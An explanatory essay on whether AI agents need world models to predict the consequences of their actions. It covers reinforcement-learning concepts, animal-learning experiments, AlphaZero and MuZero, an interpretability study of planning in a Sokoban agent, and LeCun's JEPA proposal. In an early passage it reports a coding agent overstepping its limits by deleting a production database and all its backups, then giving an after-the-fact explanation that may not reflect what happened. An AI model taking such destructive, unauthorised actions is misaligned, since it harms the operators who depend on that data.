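# Whether AI systems must predict the consequences of their actions, and what chain-of-thought reasoning contributes

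## Background: acting, predicting and reasoning in AI systems

An AI agent is a program that acts on something outside itself, observes the effect and adapts what it does next. Researchers disagree about what such a program must work out before it acts. Some, most prominently the computer scientist Yann LeCun, think a capable and reliable agent must predict an action's consequences before taking it. *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (Brown University, 2026) reports that LeCun told an audience in April 2026 that almost none of today's agents can do this. However, language models have become able to carry out long tasks without a separate component for such predictions. The only thing an observer can see them do before acting is write text.

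A robot that pushes a box illustrates the approach LeCun favours. *MoRE* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which four cameras record the box as a cloud of points, and the goal is a second cloud showing the box in its target position. The program picks 16 places on the box's surface and three pushing directions for each, which makes 48 candidate pushes. It feeds each candidate to a neural network that has learned, from about 20,000 simulated and 7,000 real episodes, how objects move when a tool touches them. The network predicts where the points will be a moment later, then uses that prediction as its next input, and repeats this until the end of the push. The program measures how far each predicted cloud lies from the goal, has the arm carry out only the best of the 48 pushes, then records the box again and repeats the process. In ten simulated trials with varied objects,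 the system succeeded in five, while an earlier system of the same general kind succeeded in two. The failures were partly due to small errors that build up when the network uses its own predictions as input.

*Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) surveys language-model systems that act mainly by issuing commands, receive text in return, and work in an environment that keeps the changes they make. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides such an agent into the language model and the "harness", the ordinary code that calls the model, carries out its commands and returns the results. One widely used harness, Terminus 2, prompts the model at each turn for an analysis, a plan, some commands and a statement of whether the task is complete, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). It has no separate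 field for the expected result, but the standard prompt tells the model to be specific in its plan about what it expects each command to accomplish, so the plan may include a prediction such as "this will remove only the temporary files". No other part of the loop is designed to compute what state the machine will be in after the commands run.

Agents of this sort can do a fair amount of real work. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the model, the unmodified Terminus 2 agent solved 21 of 36 tasks in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026). In *TerminalWorld* (2026), which drew its tasks from recordings of people at their terminals, the best of eight models solved 62.5%. The agents often used different commands from the humans, with a median overlap of 21.4% between the two sets. They were therefore not just replaying the recorded procedures, but this doesn't show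 whether they foresaw what their commands would do.

AI agents can also do damage. In April 2026 a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, and all its backups in nine seconds, according to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that the agent later wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only a staging copy (a duplicate for testing). If that account is accurate, the agent did predict the effect of its action, but wrongly. However, the model wrote this explanation after the deletion, and it may not describe anything that happened in the model before it ran the command.

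### States, actions and world models

The vocabulary for this dispute comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies agents learning from reward. A simple example is enough to introduce it. A building has a hall, an office and a store-room in a row, and a small robot has to reach a charger in the store-room.

The **state** is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here is just the room the robot is in. The **actions** are "left" and "right". A **policy** is the rule by which the agent turns what it observes into an action, and "go right everywhere" is a good policy for this building. The **transition function**, written P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′, given the present state s and the action a. If the door between the office and the store-room sticks, P(store-room | office, right) might be 0.8 and P(office | office,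 right) 0.2. These probabilities are facts about the building, whether or not the robot knows them.

A **world model** is an approximation of the transition function. A robot that has tried the sticky door 50 times and got through 41 times has a small world model if it stores the estimate 0.82. A **state representation** encodes only how things are now. For example, a network might turn a camera picture into the label "office", which by itself doesn't indicate what the action "right" will do. Real agents usually need some such encoding because they don't observe the state directly. If the hall and office have the same white walls, the robot can't tell from one picture which room it is in and has to work it out from where it has been. Similarly, the terminal agent sees the text on the screen but not the contents of the disk.

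World models can be crude. Zhu and colleagues also had their robot plan using only the assumption that the whole object moves exactly as the tool moves. This assumption is a poor world model, and the robot ended up further from its goals with it.

The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. Some researchers mean a compact internal representation used to understand the present situation, while others mean a model that predicts how the situation will change. Makers of video generators also use the term. The dispute about agents concerns the narrower sense, in which a world model takes a state and an action and predicts what comes next. A video model can generate realistic images without doing this correctly. For example, it can produce a convincing clip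 in which a cup passes behind a robot's gripper and never reappears. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) therefore distinguishes how plausible a prediction looks from how useful it is for action.

### Learned habits and planning

The robot can learn to reach its charger without any world model. It keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for each room and direction, its estimate of the reward that will follow in the long run. After each move it corrects the entry it has just used:

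Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward received, α sets the size of the correction, γ makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the new room. Suppose reaching the charger gives a reward of 1 and ends the trip, everything else gives 0, α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The first time the robot moves from the office into the store-room, Q(office, right) rises from 0 to 0.5. The next time it moves from the hall into the office, Q(hall, right) rises from 0 to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. After enough trips, "right" has the higher number in both rooms, so the robot goes right. The table does not record which rooms are next to each other. This kind of learning is **model-free**, meaning that the agent acts on learned habits or values.

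A **model-based** agent uses its world model to choose actions. With the estimate of 0.82 for the door, it can calculate the value V of going right from the office by solving V = 0.82 × 1 + 0.18 × 0.9 × V, which gives about 0.98. Turning back to the hall first has a value of about 0.79, so the agent chooses "right" without having to learn either value by trial. Comparing sequences of actions by their predicted outcomes before acting is called **planning**, and each simulated sequence is a **rollout**.

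The planner and the model-free robot respond differently when somebody moves the charger to the hall. The planner needs only the reward's new location. The doors haven't changed, so the same calculation now sends it left. The model-free robot keeps going to the store-room until enough unrewarded trips have lowered the old values. Lecture slides from McGill University's *Model-Based RL* (2026) note that when one part of a problem changes, other parts often stay the same, and give this as one reason for going beyond model-free methods.

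The drawbacks of planning are easiest to see on a physical robot. Khorrambakht, Ortiz-Haro and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPlanner*, had a person steer a robot arm through about four hours of aimless play, trained a world model on the recordings, and used it to plan how to push a T-shaped block to the middle of a board. They compared the planner with policies that imitate human demonstrations and do no planning. From 100 starting positions, the planner brought the block to within 5 centimetres of the target, at roughly the right angle, 92% of the time, compared with 70% for the best imitator. These results may overstate the planner's advantage, because the trials took place inside the same learned world model that supplied its predictions. On a real table, those predictions would sometimes have been wrong. Planning was also slow. Making a plan took just under five minutes on average, so the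 arm could wait minutes before moving, and when the real arm followed a plan, it needed a couple of seconds of computing for every 0.4 seconds of movement.

An agent can use more than one method. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) presented Dyna, a family of designs in which a single learning process works alternately on the world and on a learned model of it. The agent can use each real step both to correct its value estimates directly and to improve the model, which then generates simulated steps to learn from.

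### How a language model produces text

A language model takes a text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a fragment of one, and the model has a fixed vocabulary of many thousands. Given a description of the three rooms followed by "The robot leaves the hall, goes right and enters the", a good model puts most of the probability on "office". A program then picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

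p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

**Pretraining** sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The training program shows the model a huge amount of text and adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of each token that came next. The result is a **base model**, which continues documents. Given an exam question, it may answer it or write a second question.

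Reinforcement learning then trains the model on text that it has written itself. The model produces several answers to a problem, and a checker (a person, another model or a program that compares the result with a known solution) scores each one. The training program then makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more probable and those in low-scoring answers less probable. Pretraining supplies a correct token at every position, whereas this method typically supplies one score for a finished answer and does not specify how the model should reach it.

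In the terms used for the three-room building, the language model is a policy, the text so far is its state, and the next token is its action. As long as the model only writes, the transition function is trivial, because the new state is the old text plus one token. This is still the case when the model works through a mathematics problem. But a command in a terminal also changes a machine, and the model can predict how the machine will respond only as well as its training and the output on the screen allow.

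The word "prediction" causes confusion because every language model predicts tokens, which is different from predicting the consequences of an action. When a model writes a command to delete a folder, the probabilities of those tokens reflect how well the command fits as a continuation of the text, and are not a forecast of what will be missing from the disk afterwards.

**Chain of thought** is the text that a model writes between a question and its final answer. A model asked for 17 × 24 can output a number straight away, or it can first write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68 and that the sum is 408. Writing the steps makes each intermediate result part of the input for the tokens that follow. It also uses more **test-time compute**, which is computation used to answer a question rather than to train the model. Another way to use test-time compute is to sample many answers and take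 the most common one. A **reasoning model** is a language model trained through reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought before it answers. OpenAI's first was o1, released in 2024.

### Craik's small-scale model

The idea that thinking consists of running a model of the world is older than AI research. In 1896, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described reasoning as forming a diagram of a situation and experimenting on it mentally. *What are mental models?* quotes this passage as the first statement of the idea. AI researchers usually cite the version by Kenneth Craik, a Scottish psychologist. According to the Science Museum Group's *Craik, Kenneth James William 1914 - 1945*, he spent the Second World War in Cambridge studying how people handle military control panels and cockpits.

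In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) divided thought into three steps. A person translates outside events into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from these to further symbols, and translates the result back, for instance by building a bridge to the design. Craik thought machines could do the same. The pulleys and levers of Lord Kelvin's tide predictor looked nothing like the sea, but they combined oscillations so that the output rose and fell as the water did. This shared structure made the machine a model, and models were useful because they were cheaper, quicker or more convenient than the real thing. An organism with a "small-scale model" of the world and its own possible actions in its head could "try out various alternatives, conclude which is the best of them", and react to situations before they arose. The robot with its 48 imagined pushes tries out alternatives in nearly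 this way.

Craik argued that an organism with such a model reacts more fully, safely and competently, but he did not show that agents need one. He allowed that a mind may not function only in this way, and he called the physiological evidence scanty. He also counted words among the symbols that can model things, and observed that people can do calculations on paper that they could not do in their heads. On that view, a written chain of thought could serve as the small-scale model, provided that its statements change as the things they describe would change.

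This leaves two questions. The first is whether an agent needs explicit prediction, which means computing the expected outcome of a candidate action, in text or in its internal activations, and using it to choose. The agent in the three-room building doesn't need it, at least until someone moves the charger, but the answer is harder to determine when there are many rooms and goals and they keep changing. The second question is what reasoning models show about where capability comes from. A model that solves a problem after reinforcement learning may have learned something new, or it may have become more likely to write out a solution that the base model could already produce occasionally. A single test score can be the same in both cases.

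## What counts as predicting the consequences of an action

An agent that makes the correct turn at a junction may have predicted where the turn leads, or it may have done something simpler. Suppose a small building has two passages from the start. The left passage leads to room A, where the food is worth 10, and the right passage leads to room B, where it is worth 5. After enough trips, any competent agent turns left. To find out why, an observer has to look at what the agent has stored, or change the building and see what the agent does.

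### Five things an agent may have

The simplest is a **fixed habit**, a rule that links an action to an observation, such as "turn left at the start". The rule contains no information about where turning left leads or how good it is.

A **stored action value** is a number, such as Q(start, left) = 10, that gives the amount of reward that follows an action, but not what the agent will meet on the way or what the reward will be. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) treats such a number as the stored answer to one question about the future, whereas an agent with a predictive model can answer almost any question about it, given enough computing time. An action value is therefore a prediction only in the thin sense that it forecasts reward, and not a prediction of consequences in LeCun's sense. One way to distinguish stored values from a habit is to let the agent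 choose where to start. An agent with stored values can tell that the left passage (10) is a better starting place than the right one (5), whereas a habit only links each place to an action, which gives the agent no basis for choosing between places.

A **state representation** such as "in the left passage" differs from a stored value because it can distinguish situations that have the same value. If the food in room B were also worth 10, the two passages would have equal values, but a program reading the agent's memory could still determine which passage the agent was in.

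A **world model** gives different outputs for different actions. A researcher can test for one by holding the state fixed and varying the action. If an agent at the start can turn left or right, a world model outputs "left passage" for one action and "right passage" for the other, whereas a state representation is the same whichever way the agent is about to turn.

An agent can have a world model and not consult it when choosing an action. In Sutton's Dyna, for example, an agent can use its model only for practice, then act by looking up the values that practice improved. An implicit world model may also go unused. Some theorems show that an observer can recover a world model from a sufficiently capable policy. This means the policy contains the information, but the theorems don't establish whether the agent uses it to compare actions.

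A harder, intermediate case is an agent that uses a world model at every step, but only to work out its current state. An agent that sees only part of its surroundings needs a belief about which state it is in, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* describes the usual way of updating that belief. The agent starts from its old belief, works out where its last action has probably taken it, and corrects the result with what it now observes. It could then use the updated belief to choose its next action by fixed habit, without predicting what that action will do.

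In the last of the five cases, explicit prediction, the agent consults its world model at the moment of choice. The most direct test is to change one of the model's predictions, for example from "left leads to the left passage" to "left leads to a dead end", keep everything else the same, and have the agent choose at once. The agent will turn right if it consults the model and will still turn left otherwise.

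### Emptying a room and swapping the doors

Researchers often can't edit an agent's memory, especially an animal's, so they change its surroundings instead. Suppose they remove the food from room A. They put the agent in the left passage several times, so that it walks into room A and finds nothing, and then return it to the start. The agent has never gone from the start to the empty room.

A planner adapts at once, as it did when the charger moved in the three-room building. It now calculates a value of 0 for going left and 5 for going right, so it turns right.

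An agent with stored action values turns left. Its value for walking on from the left passage has fallen to about 0, but Q(start, left) is still 10 because the agent corrects an action's value only after taking that action from that place. With a correction size α of 0.5 and no discounting, one wasted trip lowers Q(start, left) to 5, equal to the value for turning right. The agent reliably turns right only after a second wasted trip lowers Q(start, left) to 2.5.

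This looks like a clean test for a world model, but an agent can pass it with less. The **successor representation** stores, for each state s, how often the agent can expect to visit every other state s̃ from then on:

M(s, s̃) = E[ Σ γᵗ · 1(sₜ₊₁ = s̃) | s₀ = s ]

The term 1(…) is 1 whenever the agent enters s̃ and 0 otherwise. γ makes later visits count for less, and E is the average over what may happen if the agent behaves as it usually does. To get the value of a state, the agent multiplies each expected number of visits by the reward R it has stored for that place, then adds up the results:

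V(s) = Σ M(s, s̃) R(s̃)

In the example, the agent keeps one such list for each turn it can make at the start. Without discounting, the list for "left" has one visit to the left passage, one to room A and none to room B. Before the change, the reward in room A, R(A), is 10, so left is worth 1 × 10 = 10. When the agent finds room A empty, it changes R(A) to 0, and left is then worth 1 × 0 = 0. It turns right on its first try without simulating any steps.

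Suppose the food is put back and the two doors at the far ends of the passages are swapped, so that the left passage opens into room B and the right passage into room A. The agent again learns this from inside the passages. The planner replaces two entries in its world model, combines the steps and finds that right is now worth 10. The agent with the successor representation corrects its lists for the two passages, but it hasn't set out from the start since the swap, so its list for "left" still includes room A. That list doesn't record that the agent reaches room A through the left passage, so correcting the passage's list leaves it unchanged, and the agent turns left and gets 5.

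The table gives each agent's estimates for left and right at its first choice after each change.

| | Before | Room A emptied | Food restored, doors swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 10 and 5 | 0 and 5 | 5 and 10 |
| Stored action values | 10 and 5 | 10 and 5 | 10 and 5 |
| Successor representation | 10 and 5 | 0 and 5 | 10 and 5 |
| World model consulted at the choice | 10 and 5 | 0 and 5 | 5 and 10 |

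The successor representation can also fail when only the rewards change. The expected visits are based on the agent's usual behaviour, as Carvalho and colleagues point out, so they include few visits to a place it has learned to ignore. Suppose the agent stopped opening a cupboard in room A because it was always empty. If somebody then puts food worth 20 in it, the list for "left" still has zero visits to the cupboard, so the food adds 0 × 20 = 0 to the estimated value of going left.

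People seem to use a mixture of these methods. *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with nearly the same structure. As Carvalho and colleagues describe it, participants learned two sequences, one ending in $10 and the other in $1. They then relearned only the second halves, with either the rewards or the links to the final states swapped, and had to say which starting point they now preferred. They adjusted to both changes, which a successor representation alone would not allow, but did significantly better when the rewards were swapped, which planning alone would not explain.

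Passing both tests still doesn't show that the agent consulted a world model when it chose. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) discusses agents that replay stored experiences between real steps. If such an agent discovers the empty room and then replays its old walk from the start to the left passage often enough, Q(start, left) falls without a new trip. At the start, the agent then only has to compare two Q-values. Testing it immediately after the change helps rule out this explanation, because replay takes time.

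### Tolman's rats

The tests come from the psychology of animal learning. Edward Thorndike's law of effect held that animals tend to repeat actions that have been rewarded, which is roughly how an agent with stored action values behaves. Edward Tolman's maze experiments with rats challenged the idea that this law explains all animal behavior. Russek and colleagues restate two of these experiments in the language of reinforcement learning. Latent learning involves a change of reward. The animal explores a maze before it learns where the reward is, and the experiment tests whether it then takes the shortest route straight away. The detour task involves a change of transitions. A barrier closes the usual route, and the experiment tests whether the animal takes the best remaining one without first relearning it by trial and error.

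In simulated mazes, an agent using the successor representation passed the latent-learning test but failed the detour test, where it would have walked up to the barrier. A rat that does well at latent learning may therefore have stored the places it expects to visit later, without a step-by-step model of the maze. Most of the evidence for model-based behaviour in animals and people had come from experiments that changed the reward, so the same explanation could apply to much of it. For detours, Russek and colleagues claim only some evidence in the early literature that animals can adapt to them.

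The same animal can also behave in both ways. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then feeds it until it no longer wants any. The rat presses less if its training was moderate, but Carvalho and colleagues report that it often keeps pressing if its training was extensive. So whether a rat predicts the consequences of an action depends on its history with that action.

### Thermostats and lookup tables

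A simple thermostat switches the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. It has a state representation (the temperature reading) and a fixed rule. If an electrician connects it to a cooling unit by mistake, it will switch the cooling on in a cold room and keep it on as the room gets colder. The person who installed the thermostat may have predicted that heating would warm the room, but the device didn't. A more elaborate thermostat, which records how fast the house warms up and starts the heating at 6:20 to reach 20 degrees by 7:00, does have a small world model and uses it.

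It is harder to say whether using a complete lookup table counts as prediction. A table for noughts and crosses could list the best move for every possible position. Whoever compiled it may have worked through every continuation of the game, but a program that uses the table only finds the current position and plays the move listed there. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the program still makes lines of three.

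However, a big enough table could pass that test too, because its rows could cover everything the agent has ever observed, including the news that the rules have changed. No behavioural test can rule out such a table in principle, but its size can make it implausible. If each of a building's 20 rooms either has food or doesn't, there are 2²⁰ possible arrangements, so a table with a row for every arrangement and every position of the agent needs about 21 million rows. A planner needs only 20 entries for the food and a list of which rooms connect. When an agent of limited size copes with many combinations it has never met, it is probably not using a table of ready-made answers, though it may be using something between a table and a full planner.

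### AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, can choose moves with its neural network alone or by also searching ahead. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of how the game will end. In normal play, the program also searches by applying the rules to a candidate move, evaluating the resulting position with the network, and continuing from the more promising positions. The rules are a perfect world model supplied by the programmers, and the search uses them before every move.

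Without the search, the program plays the move to which the network gives the highest probability. This looks like a habit, although a very good one. The network acquired it by learning to match the results of earlier searches, so predictions shaped the habit even though the program makes none when it plays this way. Such a network may also look ahead internally. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Jenner and colleagues that found evidence of this in a chess-playing agent.

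Even with the search on, AlphaZero relies partly on stored values, because the search rarely reaches the end of a game and the program uses the network's estimates where the search stops. If somebody reversed the rules so that checkmate lost the game, the program would adapt only partly. The search would score any checkmate it reached as a loss for the player who delivered it, but the network's estimates for more distant positions would still reflect the old rules.

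MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, plans with a learned world model instead of a built-in simulator. The model takes an action and an encoding of the position and produces the next encoding. It only has to support good predictions of rewards, moves and results, not reproduce the board, so it leaves out details that don't affect play. Under the definition used here, it is still a world model that the program consults when it chooses a move.

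### Internal planning in Sokoban

With AlphaZero and MuZero, a programmer can point to the code that does the predicting. Bush and colleagues looked for planning in an agent that has no such code. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it must push four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. It can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent, a type that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, learned by model-free reinforcement learning over 250 million steps. Its memory has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the grid, and it runs three rounds of internal computation before each move. Agents of this type had already beaten MuZero at Sokoban, and they did better when they had extra time to compute. These results suggested planning, but complicated habits might have produced them too.

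Bush and colleagues dropped the requirement for a separate world model from their definition of planning. They define an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence how it acts. They looked for each of these in turn.

They first used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. They trained one probe to read, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and another to read the direction in which the next box would leave it. Both probes did far better than equivalent ones given only the board, so the agent's memory contained information about its future moves and their effects that a simple classifier could not get from the puzzle.

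The researchers then watched these internal plans develop. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some puzzles the agent began with an obvious route that a wall blocked and replaced it with a longer one, or reassigned a box to another target. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps, which gave it 15 more rounds of computation, the plan decoded from its memory came to match its later actions more closely.

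Finally, they changed the agent's plans. They built 200 puzzles in which the agent normally walked to the boxes by the shorter of two routes. In the agent's memory, they then added the numbers that the probe associated with "never steps here" to squares on the short route, and the numbers for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route. The agent took the long route and still solved the puzzle in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer they altered, compared with 28% to 34% when they added random numbers of similar size. In another 200 puzzles, they tried to make the agent push a box along a needlessly long route, which worked in 56% to 81% of attempts, compared with 4% to 32% for random numbers.

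The interventions are strong evidence that the internal routes affect what the agent does. The evidence that it evaluates alternatives is weaker, and comes mostly from individual puzzles in which the agent seemed to discover a problem and revise its plan. Like a successor representation, the decoded facts describe what will happen if the agent carries on as it intends, rather than the effect of every action it might take. But the agent works them out afresh for each new puzzle, and it revised its plans in examples where walls appeared or disappeared, so it isn't just looking up stored expectations. The network's memory has the same layout as the grid, which may have made this easier to learn. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in another kind of network and in a small version of PacMan, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

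### Because of a prediction, or because of training

Saying that a well-trained agent turned left "in order to get the food" can mean two things. The agent may have turned left because it predicted that this would lead to food, or because turning left led to food during training, which strengthened that response. In the second case, past outcomes explain why the agent tends to turn left, but it doesn't use a prediction about this trip to make the choice.

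The difference matters most when an action's effects change. As long as left leads to food, both agents do equally well, so test scores don't show which one is predicting. If the prediction is the reason for the action, a different prediction would have led to a different action. Overwriting the memory and swapping the doors both test for this. The agent that relies on training has to experience a bad result before it changes its behavior, and some results, such as a deleted database, do serious harm even if they happen only once.

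Reinforcement learning and prediction can both explain the same agent's behaviour. Nobody programmed the Sokoban agent to plan. Training rewarded it for solving puzzles, and the resulting policy seems to predict the consequences of its actions. So we can't tell whether an agent predicts just from knowing that reinforcement learning produced its behaviour.

### What "explicit" could mean for a language model

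A language-model agent is difficult to test because it has read about so many situations. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) proposes inserting different kinds of errors into the results an agent gets from its tools. On this test, an agent that repeats the failed command shows model-free behaviour, while one that identifies the kind of error and changes its strategy shows model-based behaviour. But an agent could also have learned to try something else after a "permission denied" message without predicting what the new command would do. A closer equivalent of the swapped doors would be a note, early in the session, that the folder "cache" now points to the customer records. Later, the agent has to free some disk space. Emptying "cache" is normally a sensible way to do this, but an agent that works out what the command will now do should leave the folder alone.

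An explicit prediction states an outcome in the text, such as "this will remove only the temporary files", where an observer can read it. Upreti and colleagues use "explicit planning" for cases in which an agent sets out a multi-step plan and then carries it out, but a plan to list the folder, delete the old files and run the tests might not include the expected result of any step.

The model's choice also has to depend on the sentence. A researcher can check this by replacing the sentence with "this will remove the customer records" and letting the model continue. If the model still issues the same command, the sentence was probably a comment on a decision the model had reached in some other way.

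The prediction could instead be in the activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way to each token. A model might then compare the effects of several commands and issue one without writing any explanation. To show this, researchers would have to find information in the activations about the effects of candidate commands, including ones the model ends up not using, before it writes a command. They would then have to alter that information and see whether the model chooses differently. The Sokoban study is a template for such work, but its network had a separate piece of memory for every square, and the relevant facts in the game are obvious. A terminal session has no such grid, so researchers would first have to guess which facts about files and programs the network encodes, and where.

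## Yann LeCun's argument that agents must predict outcomes

Predictions are hard to find inside a language model, partly because nobody designed a specific component to make them. LeCun wants to build agents with such a component, so that engineers can identify where the agent makes its predictions. He published the design in 2022, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. In November 2025 he left Meta and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), which has raised $1.03 billion to build systems of this kind, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*.

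### The six modules

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes a research plan and reports no experiments. He says that almost all of its ideas come from earlier work and that he is proposing a way to combine them. The proposed agent has six modules. A robot that carries coffee across an office can illustrate what they do.

The **perception** module uses camera pictures to estimate the present state, such as where the robot, the cup and the people are. The **world model** fills in what the sensors miss and predicts how the state will change, whether on its own or because of the robot's actions. The **cost** module gives each state a number, which LeCun compares to discomfort. Part of this number is the intrinsic cost, which the designers set and training doesn't change. It might be high when the battery is low or the robot has hit something. The rest comes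 from the critic, which learns from experience how much intrinsic cost tends to follow a state.

The **actor** proposes actions and chooses one. The **short-term memory** stores past, present and predicted states and their costs, and the critic learns from these records. The **configurator** adjusts the other modules to the task. For the coffee task, it might make the perception module track the cup closely and give spills more weight in the cost.

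### Acting directly and searching for a plan

The agent can act in two ways. In Mode-1, perception encodes the observation x as a state, s[0] = Enc(x), and a learned policy A turns that state into an action, a[0] = A(s[0]). The choice does not involve the world model or the cost.

In Mode-2, the agent looks for the sequence of actions whose predicted states cost least:

minimise over a[0], …, a[T−1]: F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T])

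where s[0] = Enc(x) and s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t])

Pred is the world model, C is the cost and T is the number of steps the agent looks ahead. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the resulting states, the cost module adds up their costs, and the actor revises the sequence to lower the total. When the actor can't improve the sequence, the agent carries out the first action or the first few, observes the result and starts again.

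Suppose the coffee robot looks four steps ahead. Each state costs 1 if the robot is still on its way, 8 if it skids, and 0 once it has delivered the coffee. The direct route crosses a wet floor and has predicted costs of 1, 8, 0 and 0, a total of 9. The way round takes longer but has predicted costs of 1, 1, 1 and 0, a total of 3, so the robot goes round. If its world model doesn't represent wet floors as slippery, the predicted costs of the direct route are 1, 1, 0 and 0, a total of 2, and the robot takes that route instead.

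Engineers have used this method, called model-predictive control, for decades, usually with equations they wrote themselves. LeCun's agent instead learns its world model and its critic. He also wants every module to be differentiable, so that the agent can calculate how a small change in each action would change the total cost. It can then improve a plan through many small adjustments instead of trying sequences at random. The formula assumes that each action has one result, but LeCun thinks a full world model must be able to represent several plausible futures.

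Mode-2 is slow, and because it occupies the agent's only world model, the agent can plan for just one demanding task at a time. LeCun therefore proposes that after a search finds a good sequence of actions, the agent trains its policy A to output the same actions without a search. AlphaZero's network learned from its searches in much the same way.

### Why the model predicts representations instead of pixels

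A video frame contains many details that an agent can't predict and doesn't need. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a driver, who has to anticipate the other cars but not the position of each leaf on the trees. A model that predicts pixels has to predict the leaves too. If a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1) in the next frame, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is 0.5, a grey that will not appear.

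LeCun's alternative is the **joint-embedding predictive architecture**, or JEPA. One encoder turns the present observation into a representation, another does the same for a later observation, and a predictor predicts the second representation from the first. Training compares only the representations, so the encoders can omit unpredictable details such as the movement of leaves. An extra variable can represent whatever the present doesn't determine, such as whether an approaching car will stop, and changing its value changes the predicted future.

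This freedom to leave things out can lead to collapse, in which the encoders produce the same numbers for every picture. Prediction is then perfect, but the representations are useless. JEPA training therefore has to force the representations to differ between pictures.

Abstraction should also allow predictions further into the future. In Meta AI's example, someone watching a cook make crêpes can predict that the cook will mix the ingredients, pour the batter and flip the crêpe, but can predict the exact path of the cook's hands only a very short time ahead. LeCun proposes stacking JEPAs so that a plan at the upper level sets subgoals for the level below.

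### The argument in four premises

LeCun has not softened his view as language models have improved. He accepted in a remark to Wired, quoted by The News International, that they are "becoming really good at generating code", but said that this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports on a July 2026 talk in which he presented language models as a dead end.

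LeCun doesn't set out a formal argument for his complaint about today's agents, but it seems to need four premises:

1. A reliable agent chooses its actions by their outcomes.
2. To do so, it must predict those outcomes before it acts.
3. The predictions must come from a learned model of how the world changes.
4. Language models do not have such a model.

If all four are true, agents that consist of a language model and a harness will not be reliable.

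The claim that reliable agents choose actions by predicting their outcomes is too broad. A thermostat is reliable without doing this, and so is LeCun's own agent in Mode-1 once it has practised enough. The claim is more plausible for situations that are new to the agent and for mistakes it must not make even once. LeCun's examples are of this kind. He says a self-driving system may need thousands of trials to learn that driving too fast round a bend ends badly, whereas a person knows enough physics to slow down without having skidded first.

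### Good outcomes without prediction

The weakest part of the argument is the step from choosing actions by their outcomes to predicting those outcomes, because training can select actions by their outcomes in advance, as it did for the agent that turned left out of habit. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 driving policies in a simulator and installs the one that crashes least in a real car. That policy may contain only a rule that sets the car's speed according to the sharpness of the bend.

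LeCun accepts that agents can learn this way, but he objects that they have to try many actions in the real world, which is slow and can be dangerous. How much this matters depends on the kind of work. A developer can give a coding agent a disposable copy of a computer, let it destroy the copy and start again, millions of times if necessary, but can't do the same with a car on a public road. The developer can train the car in a simulator instead, but the simulator is itself a world model that somebody had to build, even if the car doesn't use one when it drives.

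A policy trained on very varied situations may also handle new ones. The new situations may resemble those in its training, or the network may have learned to predict consequences internally, as the Sokoban agent seems to have done. In the second case, LeCun would be right that prediction helps, but the agent would not need a separate module for it. Several theorems concern whether an agent trained on enough different goals must learn a world model.

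Experiments by LeCun and his collaborators have had mixed results on how much explicit prediction helps. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) compared planners that use learned world models with a policy that imitates expert actions and predicts nothing. When the task was to push a T-shaped block into position in a simulator, the imitation policy succeeded in 75% of attempts and LeWorldModel, a JEPA planner, in 94%. In a cube-manipulation task, the imitation policy succeeded in 84%, compared with 72% for LeWorldModel and 62% for a second JEPA planner. Only DINO-WM, which plans with a ready-made image encoder, did slightly better, at 86%. Both tasks had expert examples to copy, which favours imitation, but the results show that a policy can do well on a physical task without a predictor.

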